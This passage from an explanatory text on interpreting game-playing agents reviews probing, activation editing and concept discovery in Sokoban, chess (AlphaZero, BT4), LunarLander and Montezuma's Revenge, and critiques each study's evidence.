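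The study did not check whether the agent fails the behavioural test on the same boards where the probe fails to find the concept. An agent could also pass all the connecting tests by following the single rule of blocking any chain that is about to win. Pass rates differed somewhat between patterns, so the patterns themselves probably matter, but the study doesn't link the activations to the moves.

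### Editing a plan in Sokoban

Editing activations can supply that link. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a figure pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The figure can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is "model-free", meaning it has no built-in component for predicting what a move will do. Its network has three recurrent layers, which carry information from one step to the next. Each layer has 32 activations for every square of the grid, and the layers run three times before each move. The agent trained on 250 million steps of play.

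Bush and colleagues looked for two concepts about the agent's future moves. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square, and the second is the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each takes one of five values: up, down, left, right or never. Unlike "bishop pair", these concepts depend on the policy as well as the board, so the researchers let the agent finish each level before labelling the squares.

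Each probe used only the 32 activations at the square it was classifying, so it needed 160 weights for the five answers. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could score well by always giving it. They therefore used macro F1, which counts each of the five answers equally. The probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Adding activations from the neighbouring squares helped very little, so the network apparently stores information about a square at the matching position in its layers. When drawn on the board as arrows, the probes' answers usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

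To change this plan, Bush and colleagues added the probe's own weights to the activations. The probe's score for answer $k$ is $w_k \cdot g$, where $g$ is the list of 32 activations and $w_k$ is the list of weights for that answer, which serves as its concept vector. After the addition, the score becomes

$$w_k \cdot (g + w_k) = w_k \cdot g + \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

The probe's score therefore always rises by the squared length of the vector, but whether the agent plays differently depends on the rest of the network.

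The researchers designed levels with a short solution, which the agent normally chooses, and a longer one. In one type, the agent itself can walk a short or a long path to the boxes. In the other, the last box can reach its target by a short or a long route. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had made that move. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level the long way. They built 25 levels of each type and turned them into 200 by rotating and reflecting them. For comparison, they used random vectors of similar length.

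| Layer edited | Long walk, probe vectors | Long walk, random vectors | Long push, probe vectors | Long push, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors worked much better than random vectors in every row. In the examples that Bush and colleagues examined, the decoded plan also showed the long route after an edit. But random vectors often made the agent take the long route too, and their success rates varied by more than 30 points from one set of vectors to another. Without the comparison with random vectors, a success rate of 56% for the box route would look like stronger evidence than it is.

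The meaning of the "never" vector is also uncertain. The agent can never step onto a wall, so every wall square has the label "never", and the vector may partly stand for "wall". Treating the short path as blocked by a wall would also lead the agent to take the long one. This objection applies less to the direction vectors, but the reported success rates combine the two kinds of edit.

Other evidence supports the view that the agent plans with these concepts. When the researchers made it wait for five steps before moving, probes predicted its future behaviour more accurately with each additional round of computation, as if it were improving a plan. They also examined versions of the agent saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. Versions whose activations encoded the two concepts more clearly solved more extra levels when given time to wait. This last finding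 is a correlation, but together with the edits it makes a good case that the agent uses information about its future moves to choose the next one.

### Describing single neurons with logical formulas

Bush and colleagues chose two concepts in advance. Another approach starts from one neuron in the network and searches for the combination of concepts that best describes when that neuron is active. In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Huang and Zuo applied this approach to agents that play blackjack and LunarLander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft by firing its engines.

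LunarLander's state is a list of eight numbers, such as height and horizontal speed, so the researchers first had to create yes-or-no concepts. They cut the range of each continuous variable into four intervals, placing the cuts so that the agent's value estimates varied as little as possible within each interval. For vertical speed, the cuts fell at −0.66, −0.48 and 0.07, and they named the resulting intervals "fast descent", "slow descent", "stable hovering" and "ascent". A program then joined such concepts with "and", "or" and "not" into formulas, keeping the ten best candidates at each stage. It scored a formula by its Jaccard similarity to the neuron's activity:

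$$J = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of states in which the neuron is active, and $C$ is the set in which the formula is true. If each set has 100 states and they share 90, then $J = 90/110 \approx 0.82$.

Some descriptions are simple and convincing. One neuron matched "left leg on the ground and right leg on the ground" with a similarity of 0.984. A neuron in the blackjack agent matched hands worth 17 to 21 with a similarity of 0.92.

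A high similarity can mislead, though. One LunarLander neuron scored 0.999 with a long formula that Jiang and colleagues interpret as detecting "high-energy" states, in which the craft is high up or moving fast. One part of the formula requires the right leg to be off the ground and the horizontal velocity to be between −0.34 and 0.48, according to their table. A craft hovering low over the pad with no sideways motion would meet that condition too. Jaccard similarity also favours neurons that are almost always active. If a neuron is active in 95% of states and an unrelated formula is true in 95%, their similarity is about 0.9. The researchers left out neurons active in fewer than 5% of states, but this doesn't remove those active nearly all the time.

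To test whether the concepts affect decisions, Jiang and colleagues changed the state. When they moved the spacecraft from the right of the landing pad to the left, a neuron that responds to being on the right fell from 4.00 to −4.48, and the agent switched from the left engine to the main engine. When they changed a blackjack hand from 20 to 14, the neuron for high hands switched off and the agent drew a card instead of standing. The researchers regard this as causal evidence for their explanations. These experiments show that the action depends on the position or the hand, but changing the input may also change every other neuron, and any sensible blackjack player treats 14 and 20 differently. To test the neuron, one would keep the hand at 20 and set only that neuron to zero.

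The blackjack agent's last layer gives better evidence. The agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, and each estimate is a weighted sum of the activations the researchers analysed. The neuron for high hands has a weight of 0.37 for standing and 0.16 for drawing. With a hand of 20 its activation is 2.04, so it raises the value of standing by about 0.43 more than the value of drawing. This calculation gives the neuron's direct contribution exactly, but it doesn't show whether the agent would still stand without the neuron.

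The method may not extend to larger agents. Jiang and colleagues found that neurons matched the formulas less well in networks with wider layers, even though the agents earned similar rewards. They therefore studied a network with only 64 units per layer.

### Tracing a move in a grandmaster-level network

In large networks, single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for other units to name. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such units in BT4, a version of Leela Chess Zero trained with AlphaZero's method, reinforcement learning through self-play and search. BT4 has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of 1,024 activations for each square, and its attention mechanism passes information between squares. Lin and colleagues studied BT4 without search, and it still solved 99.6%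 of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles.

The researchers trained auxiliary models that approximate each part of the network as a sum of "features", each of which adds its own direction to the activations. Each auxiliary model has 16,384 features, but only 30 are active on any one square. Nobody specifies the features' meanings in advance. The researchers looked at the positions where a feature was most active, wrote a rule to describe them, and measured its precision (how often the rule holds when the feature is active) and recall (how often the feature is active when the rule holds). A feature for an enemy knight scored 100% on both. One for an enemy queen's threat of mate in one had 67% precision and 10% recall, perhaps because the network divides such threats among several features. Three chess players rated how consistent the features were on a scale from 1 to 5. The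 two kinds of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, while ordinary neurons averaged 2.05.

To measure a feature's influence on a move, Lin and colleagues changed the activations $h$ to

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\, a\, W$$

where $a$ is the feature's activation and $W$ is its direction. With $\alpha = -1$, the feature's contribution disappears. They then recorded how the probability of the move changed.

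Lin and colleagues' main example is a position in which White can checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and gave a pawn capture 35.8%. The checkmate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7 and Black's rook cannot defend that square, and the network used both facts. Three features carried information about the bishop from d3 to h7, and blocking that connection lowered the probability of the mating move from 28.8% to 23.4%. Another feature marks squares defended by an enemy rook. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as if the rook did defend the pawn there, the probability fell to 9.3%.

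The third result concerns White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate. When the researchers removed the feature that detects this pawn, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6%. When they instead took the pawn off the board and left the network unedited, it rose to 91.7%. Because editing a network can produce unnatural activations, it matters that the edited network behaved almost exactly as the unedited one did on a real board without the pawn.

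Lin and colleagues attribute the effect to the pawn making the network overvalue defence and so miss the win. They tested some steps in this explanation. Suppressing a feature related to queen exchanges raised the probability of the mating move by 3.6 percentage points, and copying a threat feature to another square lowered the probability of the pawn capture from 35.8% to 32.6%. These changes are much smaller than the 62-point increase from removing the pawn feature. The network clearly depends on that feature, but why is still mostly unexplained.

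The researchers also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves in many positions. The two sets had an average Jaccard similarity of 7%, or 1.6% when the network rated one move much higher than the other. A list of the concepts behind the top move would therefore leave out most of those behind the second.

Lin and colleagues studied only one network, and many of its features are hard to interpret. The auxiliary models meant to reproduce the network's computation also leave up to 40% of the variation in some layers unexplained. Their account may therefore omit some of what drives a move.

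### Comparing the tests

Suppose that a probe has found "skull on the left" in the activations of an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge. A behavioural test would present many screens on which Joe survives only if he jumps over a skull. If the agent keeps walking into skulls, that is good evidence that it is not using the concept in those situations. If it jumps over every skull, it may be reacting to anything white. Replacing the skull with a harmless white object would reveal this, but only if the experimenter thinks to try it. Even a perfect score would not show that the agent relies on the activations that the probe reads.

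To test whether the agent uses the skull concept, the experimenter could subtract the concept vector from the activations while the skull stays on the screen. If Joe then walks left, and subtracting random vectors of the same length doesn't stop him jumping, his choice depends on that direction. The direction might still stand for "danger" rather than "skull". If he still jumps after the concept vector is subtracted, the concept could still matter, because a network may store the same information in several places. In BT4, several layers had features for the bishop's control of h7, and removing any one of them had only a weak effect on the move. A change in behavior after an edit is therefore more informative than no change, especially if removing the real skull from the screen changes the behavior in the same way.

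A neuron's formula, such as "skull on the left and not on a ladder", describes when the neuron is active. In a small network, the output weights can show how much the neuron adds to each action's score. Moving the skull on the screen would test the whole policy, while setting the neuron to zero would test the neuron's role.

The tests are more informative when run on the same screens. The experimenter could check whether Joe walks into skulls on exactly the screens where the probe fails to detect them, the comparison missing from the Hex study. If he does, the probe is less likely to be detecting only a correlate of the skull, and adding the concept vector on those screens should make him jump.

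## Extracting unnamed concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them

A probe can only find a concept that someone has already defined, so the probes that McGrath and colleagues trained on AlphaZero could not reveal chess ideas that people lack. Part of AlphaZero's advantage over people may come from such ideas rather than from faster calculation. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for these ideas without labels and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. Their example of such an idea is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, a move that surprised both Lee and the commentators.

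Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They count both new combinations of familiar ideas and entirely new ideas as new concepts. They represent each concept as a vector in one layer of the network, so their method would miss any concept encoded in a more complicated way.

### Plans instead of single positions

In one position from the study, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened Black king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook (Rxh5). AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1 (Qc1) to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

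The purpose of Qc1 becomes clear only over the following moves, and the position right after it shows little more than a queen that has stepped back. Schut and colleagues call this kind of concept dynamic, meaning that it appears in a sequence of positions and motivates a plan. A static concept, such as the bishop pair, can be recognized from a single position.

To find dynamic concepts, they use AlphaZero's search. The search builds a tree of possible moves and replies, keeps an estimate of how good each branch is, and visits the promising branches more often. The researchers take the line of play that AlphaZero chooses and compare it with a line it rejected, one with a lower estimate or fewer visits. They drop the pair if the two lines are about equally good, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary. Otherwise they look for the vector $v$ that solves

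$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^{+} \geq v^\top z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \leq T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the list of activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, $z_t^{-}$ is the equivalent for the rejected line, and $T$ is the length of the line. The product $v^\top z$ scores how strongly a position shows the concept, and the constraint requires the chosen line to score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. The minimisation keeps most weights at zero, as the penalty did for the sparse probes. As written, the formula can be solved by a vector of zeros, which is useless because it gives every position the same score. A working version has to exclude this solution, for instance by requiring the chosen line to score at least 1 higher at every step.

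For example, suppose that the layer has three activations and that the chosen line differs from a rejected one by $(1, 0, -3)$. The vector with the smallest L1 norm that meets the requirement is $(0, 0, -\tfrac{1}{3})$. If a second rejected line differs from the chosen one by $(1, 0, 1)$, that vector fails, and the smallest one that satisfies both comparisons is $(1, 0, 0)$. Extra comparisons can therefore correct a vector that fitted only by accident. For this reason, Schut and colleagues also use rejected lines that branch off later, after AlphaZero has already played one or more moves of its plan.

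AlphaZero may also choose a plan because it avoids something, such as losing a piece. The inequality is then reversed, so the rejected line must have the higher score.

Even with several rejected lines, one plan of ten positions gives only a few dozen comparisons, while a vector in layer 19 has 16,384 weights. Many vectors will therefore satisfy all the comparisons, and some of them will describe only the position they came from.

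### Checks on concepts people already know

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of the same study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) first tried the method on static concepts with human labels. These concepts had no lines of play to compare, so the vector only had to give a score of at least zero to each position known to contain the concept. Schut and colleagues report that the method found good vectors from little data.

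Schut and colleagues also amplified concept vectors by strengthening their directions in the network's activations. The network's results improved, but the preprint shows the gains only as curves, so it is hard to say how large they were. Like the edits to the Sokoban agent, the improvement suggests that the rest of the network can use the direction. Vectors found without labels cannot be checked against a known answer in this way, so the case for them depends on the filters the team applied afterwards.

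### Directions missing from human games

The researchers first had to decide which part of the network was most likely to contain new concepts. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and put the activations into two tables, one for each source, with one row for each position. They computed each table's rank, the number of independent directions its rows contain. For example, the rows $(1,0,1)$, $(2,0,2)$ and $(0,1,0)$ have a rank of 2, because the second row is double the first. The team used 17,184 positions, more than the number of activations in any layer, so that the number of positions would not limit the rank.

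| Where in the network | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 |

Schut and colleagues searched layer 19, the last layer of the network's main stack, and layer 23, in the part that computes move probabilities. They chose these layers because the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned more directions there than those from human games. The inputs from the two sets of games had almost the same rank, which the researchers take to mean that the difference does not come from AlphaZero's games simply containing more varied positions.

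The 412 extra directions in layer 19 show that AlphaZero's games produce some patterns of activation that the sampled human games do not. They don't represent 412 new ideas, because rank includes directions that don't matter to play, and one concept can combine many directions. The near-equal input ranks also don't show that the two sets of games are equally varied. Two sets of positions can have the same input rank but contain different combinations of pieces, and the network's later layers respond to those combinations. Comparing totals doesn't show which directions the two tables share, so the human games may also contain some that AlphaZero's games lack.

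### Two filters

To find positions likely to involve advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points, enough for the stronger one to score about 61% against the weaker. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions disagreed about the best move, then used these positions to search for vectors. The search produced many candidates, but some represented familiar concepts and others represented nothing general.

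The teachability filter tests whether a candidate concept can help another player. For each vector, the researchers collected other positions, called prototypes, where AlphaZero's chosen and rejected lines satisfy the same constraints. They split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. The student was an earlier saved copy of AlphaZero's network. To get one that could play chess but had not learned the concept, they picked the latest copy that agreed with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the finished network's move probabilities on the training set, then measured how often the two networks agreed on the test set.

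They report that choosing the student in this way removed 97.6% of the candidates. This figure depends partly on the choice of a 20% threshold, not only on how many vectors represent something teachable.

For the concepts the paper shows, students needed fifty passes through a small set of prototypes to reach a level on the concept that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. A comparison group trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, also labelled with the finished network's moves, improved much less, so other lessons from a stronger player would not all have worked as well. But the students trained on prototypes also outperformed the comparison group on random positions. The prototypes may be more instructive examples of good chess in general, so the students' progress does not prove that they learned one specific concept.

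The novelty filter compares how well a vector can be rebuilt from AlphaZero's games and from human games. For each set of games, the researchers computed a list of basis directions, $u_1, u_2, \dots$, that together span its activations. The novelty score is

$$\min_{\beta} \left\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{\text{human}} \right\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \left\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}} \right\rVert^2$$

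The first term is the error left by the best reconstruction of the vector from $k$ human directions, and the second is the error when using $k$ of AlphaZero's directions. If these are 0.5 and 0.3, the score is 0.2, and the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the vector better. Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if the score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

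AlphaZero has an advantage in this comparison because the vectors came from its own games. Any positive difference, however small, is enough to pass the filter. The filter also compares a vector with the moves grandmasters have played, which reflect just part of what they know. A player may understand an idea but rarely get a chance to use it.

### Four grandmasters

Passing both filters shows at most that a neural network with the same design as its teacher can learn from the prototypes. To test whether people could learn from them too, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters who all hold or have held a world championship title.

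Each grandmaster received a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, they solved four puzzles for each concept without help. Each puzzle was a prototype position, and the correct answer was the move AlphaZero selected. In the second phase, they saw the same puzzles again with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third phase, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Puzzles were assigned at random to the first or third phase. The study's count of 36 to 48 puzzles per player includes the repeated ones, so each player worked on between 24 and about 31 different positions. The puzzles were not labelled by concept. The players wrote down their thoughts at each stage.

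| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

All four players improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving almost half. For the fourth player, Schut and colleagues give a gain of 6 points, which would match 7 out of 16. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, but stayed the same for three and fell for two.

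The players called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and described some of the moves as "something new" or "not natural". One said a position was very complicated and it was not easy to understand what to do. In another comment, a player who had seen AlphaZero's solution called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

One of the puzzles shows what they were reacting to. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, inviting Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's pawn move has weakened the cover around the king. In the main line, White then gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which together are worth much less, and goes on developing its pieces. White stands better with the pawn on h6 but would be lost if it had not moved. Provoking a weakness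 and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but Schut and colleagues regard the combination as new, especially since players usually sacrifice a queen for an immediate gain.

In a second puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice near White's own king, again against common advice. The grandmaster missed both ideas. On this concept, the grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles in the first phase and two of four in the third.

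### Could something else explain the gains?

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that four players are too few to draw firm conclusions from, and they call the study a proof of concept. If each player had been equally likely to do better or worse in the third phase, all four would still have done better one time in 16.

The reported statistics for the 13 concepts look stronger than they should. The average gain is 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, but that standard error is hard to reconcile with the other results. Scores rose for eight concepts, fell for two and stayed the same for three, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Even if the changes were as similar to one another as these counts allow, the standard error would be about 0.32, so the average gain would be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of seven. This calculation still treats the concepts as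 independent, although each player contributed three or four of them.

Each phase had only four puzzles per concept, so chance differences in puzzle difficulty also matter. These should partly cancel over 13 concepts, but they could easily change a single player's score by one or two puzzles. The first player, who started from zero, accounts for almost half of the total gain.

Practice is harder to rule out, because no control group solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between. By the third phase, the players had spent hours on puzzles of this type and had seen the answers to the first set. They had probably noticed that the obvious move was often wrong. A player who became more suspicious of obvious moves would score higher without having learned any of the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that elite players look for surprising moves anyway,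 so they are less likely to be influenced in this way. That is plausible, but the players solved only 13 of 52 puzzles at the start, so there was plenty of room for a general change of approach to help.

The teachability test included a control group of students that trained on random positions, and the grandmaster study could have included a similar control. Some grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's continuations for positions unrelated to the concepts. Alternatively, each player could have been tested on both their own concepts and another player's. A general change of approach would raise scores on both sets, while learning a specific concept would raise them mainly on the set the player had studied. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) used a control of this kind with learners who practised two basic chess tactics, forks and pins. It compared useful explanations of recommended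 moves with placebo explanations and with no explanations.

The result is also hard for others to check because AlphaZero's code and games belong to DeepMind. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extended the search for dynamic concepts to the open-source Leela Chess Zero and released its code, so others can test the method, though not the original concepts. The AlphaZero study also used only standard chess. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) found that vectors for familiar concepts became less accurate when the pieces started from shuffled squares, so the new concepts may also depend on familiar layouts.

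*Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that few researchers have tried to use superhuman chess programs for teaching. Evidence on a much larger scale comes from Go, where professionals have trained with engines for years. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured "strategic tension", which is high when many groups of stones and contested areas depend on one another, so that one move can affect several of them. They estimated these dependencies by adding random stones and recording which areas changed together in the predictions of KataGo, an open-source engine. Professional games after 2016 had more tension than earlier ones, closer to the level of the engine Leela Zero.

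This suggests that people can absorb something from engines without anyone putting it into words. But the study only observes a trend, with no comparison group of professionals who trained without engines. The increase began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory. Cerioli and colleagues link the early part of the rise to the weaker programs of that period. This is possible, but other changes in professional Go could also have contributed. The Go study has a larger sample than the grandmaster study, but the grandmaster study measured the same people before and after a specific lesson.

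### A concept without a word

Schut and colleagues say that labels oversimplify their concepts. Their best label for the concept behind Qc1 is "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". They describe the concept from the bishop and queen puzzles as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic and preventive goals. Both descriptions could apply to hundreds of games, so a player who knew only these descriptions would be unlikely to find either move.

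They also tried to relate the second concept to familiar ones, using a graph that links concepts according to how strongly they are related and how often they occur together. The graph linked the concept to White's "space" and to "recapture". These links fit the puzzles, in which White gains room and later wins back material, but they don't define the concept.

The prototypes therefore serve as the explanation. Chess coaches often teach this way, giving students a series of puzzles on one theme and letting them work out the idea. The concept is missing from the user's vocabulary, and the examples are meant to add it without giving it a name. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters partly because such players are good at finding patterns in examples, and they expect that other people might need different teaching methods.

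Examples are more ambiguous than a definition because several ideas usually fit them. A player who sees Qc1 might conclude that White should move its pieces to the queenside when the attack on the king has stalled, or that a queen is often better placed further back. Both ideas fit this position but lead to different moves in others. The test puzzles can reveal a wrong guess only if the two ideas give different answers to them. A correct answer shows only that the player found AlphaZero's move, possibly for a different reason. The missing labels also made the task harder, because the players had to guess which puzzles belonged together.

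Without a word for a concept, a user also cannot ask whether it was the reason for another move, or tell a colleague that it doesn't apply in a given position. A new term would make this possible, but someone would first have to establish where the concept applies. Schut and colleagues suggest an interactive lesson in which players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies. A player who thought the point of Qc1 was to retreat the queen could then retreat it in another position and find out what goes wrong.

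## Answering "why not do this instead?" in the user's terms

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's plans had no words for the ideas behind them. A newcomer to Montezuma's Revenge already knows the words "skull", "ladder" and "key" but not the rules that connect them. Sreedharan and colleagues developed a method that finds such rules and uses them to explain why the user's suggested alternative (the foil), such as walking left instead of jumping, would be worse than the agent's plan.

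### The question and the vocabulary

The user first lists concepts that seem relevant to the task and supplies examples. The system trains a classifier for each concept on these examples. It can then convert any state $s$, either pixels or the contents of the game's memory, into $\mathbb{C}(s)$, the set of concepts that hold in that state.

The agent presents its plan, and the user replies with a foil. In the researchers' version of the game, jumping over the skull and fetching the key costs 20 in total. Planning research usually counts costs, which an agent tries to keep low, instead of rewards. One foil is to walk left into the skull. Another is to attack the skull, an action the researchers added to the game for illustration, and then walk on.

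The system runs the foil step by step in the agent's model of the task. This model can be anything that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and the cost, such as a simulator or a neural network. The run shows whether the foil fails or merely costs more than the plan. If the foil is at least as good as the plan, the system can switch to it. Otherwise it has to find a reason the user can understand.

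The reason takes its form from automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions from explicit descriptions of a task. These descriptions are often written in a language called PDDL and list each action's preconditions (what must be true for the action to work), effects and cost.

A complete description of the game in a newcomer's words may be impossible. The method therefore relies on a local symbolic approximation, a description that only has to be right for a set of states $\hat{S}$ near the plan and the foil. For every action $a$ and every state $s$ in this set, it must satisfy

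$$a^{\mathbb{C}}(\mathbb{C}(s)) = \mathbb{C}(T(s,a)) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{cost}^{\mathbb{C}}(\mathbb{C}(s), a) = \text{cost}(s,a)$$

Here $T(s,a)$ is the next state according to the agent's model, and $a^{\mathbb{C}}$ is the symbolic version of the action. The first equation means that applying the symbolic action to the concepts gives the same result as running the real action and then checking which concepts hold. An action that fails in the model must also fail in the description. The second equation requires the costs to match. A third condition defines the goal as the concepts shared by all the goal states in the set.

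If the approximation covers every state that two plans pass through, the better plan in the agent's model is also the better one in the approximation. The researchers prove that an approximation exists for any finite set of states and actions, but their proof creates a separate concept for every state, and no user has a vocabulary like that. The system learns only as much of the approximation as it needs to refute the foil.

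### Finding the missing precondition

Suppose the foil fails when Joe tries to move left with the skull beside him, and the user's concepts are "skull on left", "on a ladder" and "holding the key". The system adds the negation of each, for six concepts in total. A precondition that was true in the failing state cannot explain the failure, so the candidates are the three concepts that were false: "no skull on left", "on a ladder" and "holding the key".

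The system then gathers other states by taking random walks of limited length from states in the plan or the foil. It tries "move left" in each state and, whenever the move succeeds, eliminates every candidate precondition that is false there, because an action can't succeed without its preconditions. If Joe steps left off the foot of a ladder without the key, this eliminates "holding the key". If he later walks left along a platform, this eliminates "on a ladder". Only "no skull on left" remains, so the system explains that moving left failed because this condition was false. It gives only one missing precondition, even if there are several, because research on explanation in the social sciences has found that people prefer selective explanations.

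A failed move doesn't rule anything out. If Joe can't move left in a state without a skull, a wall may be blocking him, so the failure isn't evidence about the skull.

Now suppose the user had never mentioned skulls. The same two successful moves would eliminate both remaining candidates. Something must have caused the failure, so an empty list means the vocabulary is too small to explain it. The system reports this and can ask the user for more concepts. But when the right candidate is missing, a wrong one may survive by accident, and then the system doesn't detect the gap. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) warns of a similar mistake in systems that interpret people's instructions.

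The method assumes that all of an action's preconditions must hold at once. The full rule for moving left, "not next to skull or has sword", doesn't have this form, but the system can treat it as one compound concept and compute it from the two classifiers, with no extra work for the user. Any logical combination of concepts can be rewritten as a set of "or" phrases that must all hold. But the number of candidates grows quickly. Ten concepts and their negations can form 180 two-part "or" phrases, not counting those that are always true. An "or" phrase also holds in at least as many states as either of its parts, which makes it harder to confirm.

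### Finding a hidden cost

Attacking the skull works, but it costs more than jumping. To explain this, the system learns an abstract cost function, which gives the least that an action can cost when certain concepts hold:

$$\text{cost}^{abs}(\{c_1,\dots,c_k\}, a) = \min\{\text{cost}(s,a) : c_1,\dots,c_k \text{ all hold in } s\}$$

The search goes through the foil one action at a time. For each action, it picks the concept that guarantees the highest cost from those that hold when the action is taken. For example, suppose an attack costs 500 next to a skull and 1 anywhere else, and Joe attacks on the lowest platform with the skull on his left. Some sampled attacks on the lowest platform cost 1, so "on the lowest platform" guarantees a cost of at least 1. Every sampled attack with a skull on the left cost 500, so "skull on left" guarantees at least 500. The search adds up the guaranteed costs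 and has refuted the foil once the total exceeds the plan's cost of 20. The user learns that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500.

If single concepts aren't enough, the search starts again and allows two concepts per action, then three, and so on. If it allows as many concepts as the vocabulary contains and still doesn't exceed the plan's cost, it reports that the vocabulary is too small. The procedure doesn't always find the shortest explanation, but the researchers found it effective in their tests.

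Sampling too few states leads to overconfident conclusions in both searches. The lowest cost in a sample can be higher than the true minimum but never lower, so the system might claim "at least 500" when the attack costs less in some unsampled state. In the search for preconditions, too few samples leave false candidates on the list.

### How much confidence a surviving concept deserves

A concept that is true almost everywhere, such as "not on a rope", can hold during many successful moves without being a precondition for them. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore calculate how likely each candidate is to be a real precondition.

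Let $q$ be the current belief that a concept is a precondition and $p$ the share of sampled states in which it holds. A precondition must hold whenever the action succeeds. The researchers assume that any other concept holds in those states as often as it does overall, which is $p$. After one successful action in a state with the concept, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$q' = \frac{q}{q + p(1-q)}$$

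Take a classifier that makes no errors, a starting belief of 0.5 and a concept that holds in 90% of states. The first success raises the belief to $0.5/(0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5) = 0.526$, and the second raises it to $0.526/(0.526 + 0.9 \times 0.474) = 0.552$. After $n$ successes, all with the concept present, the belief is

$$\frac{1}{1+p^n}$$

A single success without the concept would reduce the belief to zero. The table shows how strongly the result depends on how common the concept is.

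| Share of states with the concept | Belief after 10 successes | Successes needed for a belief of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.999 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 28 |
| 99% | 0.53 | 293 |
| 99.95% | 0.501 | 5,888 |

This explains an odd result from the tests on Montezuma's Revenge. For one foil on the first screen, the search found the correct precondition but gave it a probability of only 0.511, because the concept was very common. The rarest concept in the game's vocabulary held in 0.05% of sampled states, so its negation held in 99.95%. Under the simple formula, a concept that common reaches 0.511 after 88 successes. (The researchers' own calculation also allowed for classifier errors.)

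The search had eliminated every other candidate after about 100 samples, but the probability stayed low because the formula evaluates each concept separately and doesn't account for whether the others have been eliminated. If the user were certain that the vocabulary included the missing precondition, the remaining candidate would have to be the right one. A probability of 0.511 allows for the possibility that the precondition isn't in the vocabulary.

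The system gives an explanation only if its probability is above a threshold, which someone has to choose. With a threshold of 0.9, the user would have received no answer about any of the three foils on the first screen, although the search was right about all of them. The researchers suggest setting the threshold according to how much harm a wrong explanation would do, including the loss of the user's trust.

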